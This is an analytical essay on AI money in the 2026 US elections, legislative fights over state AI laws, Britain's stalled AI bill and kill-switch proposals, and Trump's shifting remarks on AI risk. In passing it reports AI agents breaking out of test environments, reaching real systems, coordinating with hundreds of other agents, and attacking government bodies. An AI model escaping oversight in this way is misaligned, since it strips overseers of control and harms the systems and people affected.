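AI groups also spent money on candidates who were already likely to win. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, calculates that safe contests made up 61 per cent of the races that crypto and AI groups entered, but received only 18 per cent of their money.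 A win rate counts a small contribution to a certain winner the same as millions spent on a close race.

Such contributions may still influence members of Congress who would have been elected without them. White argues that they reward loyal politicians, and a member who receives one may be more willing to meet with the donor.

The win rate also depends on whether primary victories count. By early July, Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Alex Bores had won, according to CNBC. Most of those wins were in primaries. After November, its candidates had won 10 of 17 seats. In Alabama, for example, the network spent $960,000 to help Republican Rhett Marques in a primary, but he then lost to a Democrat, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

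A loss alone also can't show whether AI spending helped or hurt a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The defeat was a shock because Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Republicans lost all over the country, including in races that AI groups ignored. The spending might have gained Graham two points in a race she lost by more than that, or it might have lost her votes.

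Winning candidates don't always share their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

### Adverts that don't mention AI

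Much of this money paid for adverts that were not about AI. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* (2026) reports that in the early primaries both networks' adverts largely left out AI and concentrated on immigration, Trump and health care. Even if these adverts changed thousands of votes, that would show only that advertising works, because a voter who saw an advert about immigration and then chose the candidate it praised was not expressing an opinion on AI and may not have known that AI money paid for the advert.

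The choice of subjects is slightly better evidence of what campaign strategists believed. Leading the Future had a reason to avoid talking about AI, since most Americans want more regulation of it. Public First held the popular position but still talked mostly about other things. Its strategists probably thought that voters agreed with them about AI but cared more about other issues.

### The Bores primary

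AI did become an issue in one race. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a former employee of the software company Palantir, helped lead the RAISE Act through the legislature. The act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the primary would probably win the seat.

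Leading the Future made Bores its main target. Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded lawmakers to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting rules and penalties before she signed it. According to CNBC, the network accepted the weaker version but opposed Bores because he had pushed for the stronger one. In an early advert, the network warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

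The network spent about $8.2 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Another super PAC, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million backing Bores. On 23 June Bores finished second, behind Micah Lasher, another assembly member, and ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family.

Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, lost even though groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future did. This makes it hard to attribute his defeat simply to AI money, though NDTV Profit suggests that it may have been Leading the Future's highest-profile achievement.

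Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety campaign group Encode AI, argued almost the opposite. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash against its attacks brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks did make Bores better known. But he also had over $18 million of outside support, and serious candidates often rise in the polls as voters start to pay attention. To support Calvin's account, we would need evidence that the attacks themselves increased support for Bores, such as a survey of voters in the district in which a random half saw the adverts.

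Lasher's record is the strongest reason not to treat the result as voters' judgement on AI regulation. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, campaigned on AI safety and supported a moratorium on building data centres. A voter who wanted strict rules for AI could choose either of the two leading candidates. In the earlier model, d was close to zero, so even voters who cared strongly about AI had little reason to choose between them on that issue.

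Leading the Future may have wanted to frighten other politicians more than to change who held one seat. White told WYSU that one junior member would have little effect on regulation, and that the winning side would use its victories as a threat. After losing, Bores said the donors had set out to "make people afraid to stand up to them" and had failed.

The evidence since then mostly supports Bores on this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won election to Utah's state senate after defying White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws, won seats in Congress in November. However, Public First helped Rutinel and Wiener, and politicians who were frightened into silence would be much harder to notice.

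Leading the Future also seems to have lost support because of the race. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again.

The day before the primary, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a broader explanation for the network's difficulties in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026). Piper argued that Fairshake had succeeded in 2024 because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, so politicians could give the industry what it wanted without upsetting anyone. Piper added that Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI, so the same methods would fail.

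Piper is probably right that voters care more about AI than about cryptocurrency. But voters' low interest in cryptocurrency did not protect the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent $64 million in 2026 trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate and failed. A bad year for Republicans can defeat an industry's candidates whether or not voters care about the industry. Piper may also overstate how much voters cared about AI, since few of those polled that month by Piper's own magazine, The Argument, treated it as a top issue.

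### What the 2028 contenders say

Possible presidential candidates were already treating the subject carefully. None of the Democrats Axios questioned in August endorsed Sanders's call to stop building machines beyond human control, and some, including Pete Buttigieg, did not reply.

Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to a direct answer. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he said, before moving on to America's energy needs. He wanted faster permits and wanted large technology companies to pay for improvements to the energy system, neither of which would make an AI system easier to control.

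Representative Ro Khanna did not directly address Sanders's proposal. He supported a pause on building data centres in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and said AI should develop in line with the principles of Pope Leo's encyclical on the subject. Senator Chris Murphy's office sent Axios an essay in which Murphy dismissed companies' talk of ethical AI as "whitewash". This criticism does not show whether he would stop the companies.

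Sanders's wording was easy to agree with, since hardly anyone wants machines that humans can't control. A candidate could have said yes and added that current systems are controllable. Nobody did, which suggests that they thought the question was about halting AI development.

Their caution may not last. In late 2025, when Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on data centres, most of the Democrats whom reporters asked rejected the idea. By August 2026 candidates from both parties were calling for state-level pauses, and New York had passed a one-year moratorium on the largest sites. Governors Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and JB Pritzker of Illinois, both possible contenders, had also turned against projects they once welcomed. But data centres have neighbours who can complain about noise, water and electricity bills, while pressure for a pause in AI development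 would have to come from people worried about something they cannot see.

One possible contender, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, did mention the most extreme risk after the election. In his re-election victory speech, he said that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their own creation "risks human extinction". He was using the companies' own warnings to attack them, and the remark did not commit him to a pause, a ban or any other policy.

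## Whether stated views change policy

A remark like Jon Ossoff's warning about extinction could change policy if it moved other politicians or officials to act. There is little good evidence that this happens often with AI. Republican objections helped defeat a ten-year block on state AI laws in July 2025, but President Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order five months later. The British government still had no AI bill of its own in early December 2026, after nearly two years of campaigning in Parliament. Trump's remarks about AI became milder during autumn 2026, but his administration had already taken its main steps.

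### How a statement could matter

A statement could affect policy by at least four routes.

| Route | How it would work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | A speech, debate or bill makes ministers deal with an issue they would have left alone | Ministers take it up soon afterwards, and no other event explains why |
| Signalling to colleagues | Others learn that a position is safe to hold, or that a bill lacks the votes | Leaders rewrite a bill to meet the objections |
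| Binding the speaker | A promise makes it embarrassing to do nothing | The speaker keeps the promise when it has become costly |
| Guiding officials | Civil servants treat the statement as an instruction | Budgets, guidance or internal papers that follow from it |

The rival explanation is that politicians state views to win voters' approval, and that policy changes for other reasons, such as incidents, lobbying or a change of leader. David Mayhew (1974), in *Congress: The Electoral Connection*, argued that voters reward members of Congress for taking positions they like, whether or not anything comes of them. If so, a politician can benefit from a speech against superintelligence even if no policy follows.

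These accounts are hard to tell apart because the same events prompt both speeches and policies. When an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, politicians condemn it within days and ministers may announce a measure within weeks. The measure follows the speeches, but ministers might have announced it without them.

A close match between what a politician asked for and what the government did is better evidence of influence than timing is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government announces a measure on AI soon after a campaign's letter, during a summer of AI incidents. This might be 60 per cent likely if the letter had influence and 50 per cent likely if it had none. Someone who began at 50 per cent should then put the chance of influence at 0.6/(0.6 + 0.5), or 55 per cent, so the timing alone should barely change their view. If the measure also copied an unusual provision from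 the campaign's text, those likelihoods might be 20 and 2 per cent, and the chance of influence would rise to 91 per cent.

Comparing countries would also help. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, describes reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. A researcher could check whether countries with an active campaign in their legislature responded differently from countries without one. Canada would be a poor example of a country without a campaign, since lgonza and a co-author report that one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months.

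### How often policy follows public opinion

Research on other subjects gives a rough idea of what to expect. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, identified 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy changed in 231 of these cases, and in 153 of those 231 (66 per cent) it moved in the same direction as opinion. That is better than chance, though events may have changed both opinion and policy, and politicians may sometimes have influenced public opinion.

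Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. Once Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent people and organised interests wanted, the average citizen's preference made almost no difference.

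Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the same proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time. Because the two groups agreed so often, it is very hard to show which of them politicians listened to.

The 43 per cent figure matters most for AI. Even if polls show large majorities for an off switch, a law is not likely, because most proposed changes fail even when they are popular. For the same reason, politicians who oppose a change will tend to look more influential than those who propose one. The American senators in the next case were trying to stop a change, while the British campaigners were trying to bring one about.

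### The ten-year block on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House passed Trump's spending and tax bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known the clause was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

Opposition then grew among officials who stood to lose power. State attorneys general and legislators from both parties objected publicly, as did 17 Republican governors, according to Eichen and colleagues. Senate supporters changed the clause, partly to satisfy budget rules, so that states with AI laws would lose access to $500 million of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to cut the block to five years and to exempt some laws,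 including those on children's online safety. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the clause.

This is fairly good evidence that statements affected policy by signalling to colleagues. Republicans held 53 seats and could lose only three votes on the whole bill, so a few firm objectors could threaten it. The offer to shorten the block and exempt some laws came after the objections and addressed them.

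Fewer senators influenced the outcome than the 99-1 vote suggests. Even Cruz, who had championed the block, voted to remove it, so by then many senators were probably joining a result they could no longer prevent. A handful of Republicans may have decided the outcome before the vote.

The Senate also faced pressures other than the statements. Eichen and colleagues' April 2025 poll had found 58 per cent of Americans in favour of strict government regulation of AI, and the Senate's decision was consistent with that. But Eichen and colleagues leave open what motivated the lawmakers, and few voters can have been following one clause of an enormous tax and health care bill. Governors had a direct interest in keeping their powers. AI companies wanted the block and lost, which counts against the idea that the industry always gets its way. But other industries were on the winning side, including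 the music business in Blackburn's home state of Tennessee, which wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of singers' voices.

The victory was also short-lived. After Republicans failed to put a similar block into the annual defence bill, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. The order directed the administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal funds from them, according to an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier on the blog Schneier on Security.

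An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Sanders and Schneier overstate its effect when they write that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. Members of Congress were still arguing about a three-year block in June 2026, which would have been pointless if the order had settled the question. Sanders and Schneier also describe Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating the earlier block, although the House had passed the bill containing it.

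But they are right that Trump gave the industry something the Senate had refused. A senator's objection is powerful when party leaders need that senator's vote, but a president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress.

### Britain's promised AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme for the session, said more cautiously that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) complained that some 20 months later there was still no bill and no consultation. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no dedicated AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

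Governments usually keep their pledges more reliably than this. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, studied more than 20,000 pledges from 12 countries and found that parties governing alone, as Labour does, were the most likely to keep them. Backbenchers also reminded ministers of the AI pledge. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Alex Sobel called on Labour to keep its promise with a bill that made the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. But Labour had promised only to regulate powerful models, so it could have kept its pledge without passing the ban Sobel wanted.

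The campaign in Parliament moved from signatures to debates and then to legislation. After the two Lords debates of January 2026, Sobel tabled new clause 12 (NC12), which ControlAI helped draft, on 18 March as an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. lgonza and their co-author say that eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it, and that this was the first time Parliament had considered binding powers against catastrophic AI risk.

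The text, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. To use them, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- something had compromised an important computer network
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life

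The minister would then have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies. The government would have to publish a report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI that could escape human oversight.

NC12 shared a weakness with the American Kill Switch Act. It applied only to AI systems available to "a substantial number" of people in the UK or to essential services. NC12 might not have covered a model that escaped from its developer's tests before release, as OpenAI's did four months later, even if the model was running in a British data centre.

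MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside dozens of other amendments but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three votes they held, which the government won by margins of between 84 and 178. NC12 would probably have lost too, but without a vote nobody can tell how many MPs beyond its sponsors would have supported it.

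### The superintelligence bill and the government's answer

Stan reports that Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, using a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill would create criminal offences for developing superintelligence and require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant authorities. The definition describes what a system could do to a government and does not mention its intelligence. It would be difficult to apply before a model is trained, because developers often discover what the model can do only afterwards.

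Private members' bills like this one rarely become law, so Sobel was probably trying to influence the political agenda. Sobel wrote that the bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". The government responded at once but mostly refused. It would not back the bill, though it was "exploring" narrower action, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

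Three days later, on the date of the letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, the government also rejected a "kill switch". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, had already proposed one in the Lords. A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue* (2026) that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in the UK would not stop development elsewhere. This is a poor objection to NC12, which was meant for emergencies caused by systems in data centres that Britain can switch off, though it is a reasonable objection to expecting much from a ban in one country.

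The government's tone then changed. In late September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

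A week after the speech, on 19 October, the government did propose a law, through its own amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the amendment lets ministers gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. That phrase brings the bill close to the subject of alignment, but what the phrase covers is not clear. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example in November, the minister said he might have to write to her.

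In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the amendment much more broadly, saying it gives ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The amendment's reach will depend partly on later regulations, which the government says it will consult on. Even if Smith is right, a power to inspect companies is different from the power to order a shutdown that Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted.

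### Incidents or campaigners

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) described AI agents that had broken out of test environments, reached real computer systems and, in one case, coordinated with hundreds of other agents over several days. "That is why the Government is already acting," Narayan said, and listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

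The statement came the day before Sobel introduced the bill and Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, so neither event can have caused the measures in it. Miller also writes that the Hugging Face breach is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the cyber bill. Ministers have a reason to credit events rather than critics on their own back benches, but the dates support their account here.

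NC12 came four months before the Hugging Face breach became public, so the incidents can't explain everything campaigners did. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that proposals often wait for years until a crisis creates an opening for them. On that theory, NC12 was useful because peers who wanted a shutdown power in September already had a model to work from. But the government used the opening for a weaker measure of its own.

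A more direct test is to compare the government's position with what campaigners asked for. In the Lords debate of 8 January, one peer urged the government to take three steps, according to Parallel Parliament.

| Request in January 2026 | Government's position by early December |
|---|---|
| Recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction | The prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of "significant harm" and loss of human control |
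| Prevent its development in the UK | Narayan said that copyright law and a lack of infrastructure already did so |
| Champion an international agreement to prohibit it | Burnham sought a G20 agreement on keeping humans in control of AI |

None of the answers provides what the peer asked for, and the second is legally doubtful. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". The owners of unlicensed material may sue a developer who trains a model on it, but no law forbids the training itself.

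The G20 promise is the closest match. The letter of 11 September asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty, and within weeks he told the Labour conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20. But a prime minister about to chair the G20 might well have chosen AI anyway, since it was the year's biggest technology story, and Burnham did not adopt the ban the letter called for.

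By 30 November Burnham sounded much more like the campaigners. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told a committee of MPs the world was at a "tipping point" and that AI systems able to improve themselves had "come a lot closer". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. It mentions the cyber bill and £500 million for AI testing and defences, but no AI bill.

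Burnham attributed the warning to a briefing from the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the heads of AI companies. Here officials guided the politician, which is the reverse of the usual route. But the institute grew out of commitments that the previous government made at Bletchley Park in 2023, so one prime minister's stated concern about AI led to the creation of the body whose evidence alarmed another three years later. Anyone who looked only at the months after a speech would miss such a slow effect.

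Pressure for a bill was still growing. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop unsafe development. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a new regulator able to pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Because most of the committee's members are Labour MPs, it is harder for a Labour government to ignore than a campaign group.

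Earlier British campaigns suggest that the number of signatures matters. Sixty-four per cent of MPs signed Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, a large enough majority to pass a law, whereas about 7 per cent had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. The government included a climate bill in its programme 18 months after the Big Ask's launch, and the Climate Change Act followed two years later. But around 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs as part of the campaign, so the signatures may have been more a sign of public pressure than a cause of the law.

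### Who meets British ministers

Industry lobbying could also explain why there is no AI bill. lgonza and a co-author counted meetings about AI in the government's transparency records for October 2024 to December 2025.

| Meetings with ministers about AI | Industry | Campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| All departments | At least 530 | About 1 (ControlAI only) |
| Technology department | 314 | 0 (ControlAI only) |
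| Technology department, Google and DeepMind compared with all groups outside industry | 37 | 28 |

They put the ratio of industry to other voices in the technology department's AI meetings at 8.7 to 1, but their other figures, 314 and 28, give a ratio of 11.2 to 1. Both ratios show a large imbalance, and they may differ because the paper counted organisations in one place and meetings in another.

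The comparison with ControlAI is much less informative. ControlAI concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, and companies on ministers. The industry total covers more than 50 organisations, an average of at most about ten meetings each. lgonza and the co-author, who have links to ControlAI, acknowledge that the figures are not directly comparable.

The records also omit meetings with ministers' special advisers, informal contact and the work of companies' own government affairs staff, so the true number of industry contacts is higher. A meeting is not proof of influence either. Part of the technology department's job is to attract investment, and a meeting that counts as AI-related may have been about data centres or skills. A company could even have used a meeting to ask for safety rules.

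Even if industry access did keep an AI bill out of the government's programme, it would not easily explain why ministers proposed a clause on AI agents in October 2026, unless that access had suddenly fallen. The summer's incidents explain the change better. Lobbying may help to explain why the clause was so narrow. A researcher could look for signs of this by comparing the clause with companies' written requests to the government.

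### Trump's remarks in the autumn of 2026

Trump has far more power over policy than Sobel or a single senator, so a change in his stated views should be easier to connect with government action. Between September and November 2026, he made several remarks about AI risk that seem to conflict, while his administration took steps of its own.

| Date | What Trump said | What the administration did |
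|---|---|---|
| 14 September | The idea of AI destroying humanity is a "hoax" | |
| September | The only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president | |
| 29 September | The new accord is "morally binding" | Signed a voluntary safety accord with AI companies |
| 4 October | | Announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence |
| Early November | "I don't mind guardrails", if they do not leave the US far behind China | |
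| 19 November | "We oppose any form of robust regulation" | |

The Associated Press reported the September post about guardrails, and the Washington Examiner reported the task force. Reuters reported the first of the two November remarks, and Bloomberg reported the second.

Trump's milder words probably did not cause the action, because the accord and the task force both came before he accepted guardrails in November. They also came after his "hoax" remark, which evidently did not stop officials from working on AI risk. An agreement with several companies takes time to prepare, so officials may already have been negotiating the accord when he made that remark.

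Trump's views may also have changed less than the quotations suggest. A person can, without contradiction, think that extinction is a fantasy, accept modest precautions against hacking, and oppose any rule strict enough to slow American companies down. The accord fits all three views because it deals with practical dangers and has no penalties. The September post is harder to reconcile with this reading, since it ruled out every guardrail except the president, and within two months Trump was willing to accept others.

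Several pressures could have produced this softer tone. Reports that an AI agent had attacked US government websites appeared days before the accord. Most Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, and Republicans were about to face the midterm elections. AI companies also had reasons to sign, since a voluntary promise burdens them less than a law and may make legislation seem less urgent. All of these pressures encouraged a public gesture with few obligations, so the accord cannot show which mattered most.

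In his statement of 19 November, Trump returned to opposing regulation. Republicans had by then lost both chambers of Congress, so the election no longer gave him a reason to reassure voters. The timing is a small clue, but he was also speaking to foreign leaders that day and may have been more concerned with resisting international rules than with describing policy at home.

A large increase in the next budget for the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute would be a better sign that Trump's acceptance of guardrails had guided officials. The American body has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one, according to the Associated Press.

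Trump's words could still matter by changing what other Republicans feel able to say. If they do, more Republicans should sponsor or cosponsor bills on advanced AI in 2027, and the increase should be greatest among members who most fear a primary challenge from Trump's supporters. If the increase is about the same for all Republicans, the more likely cause is the incidents or the election result, which affected the whole party.
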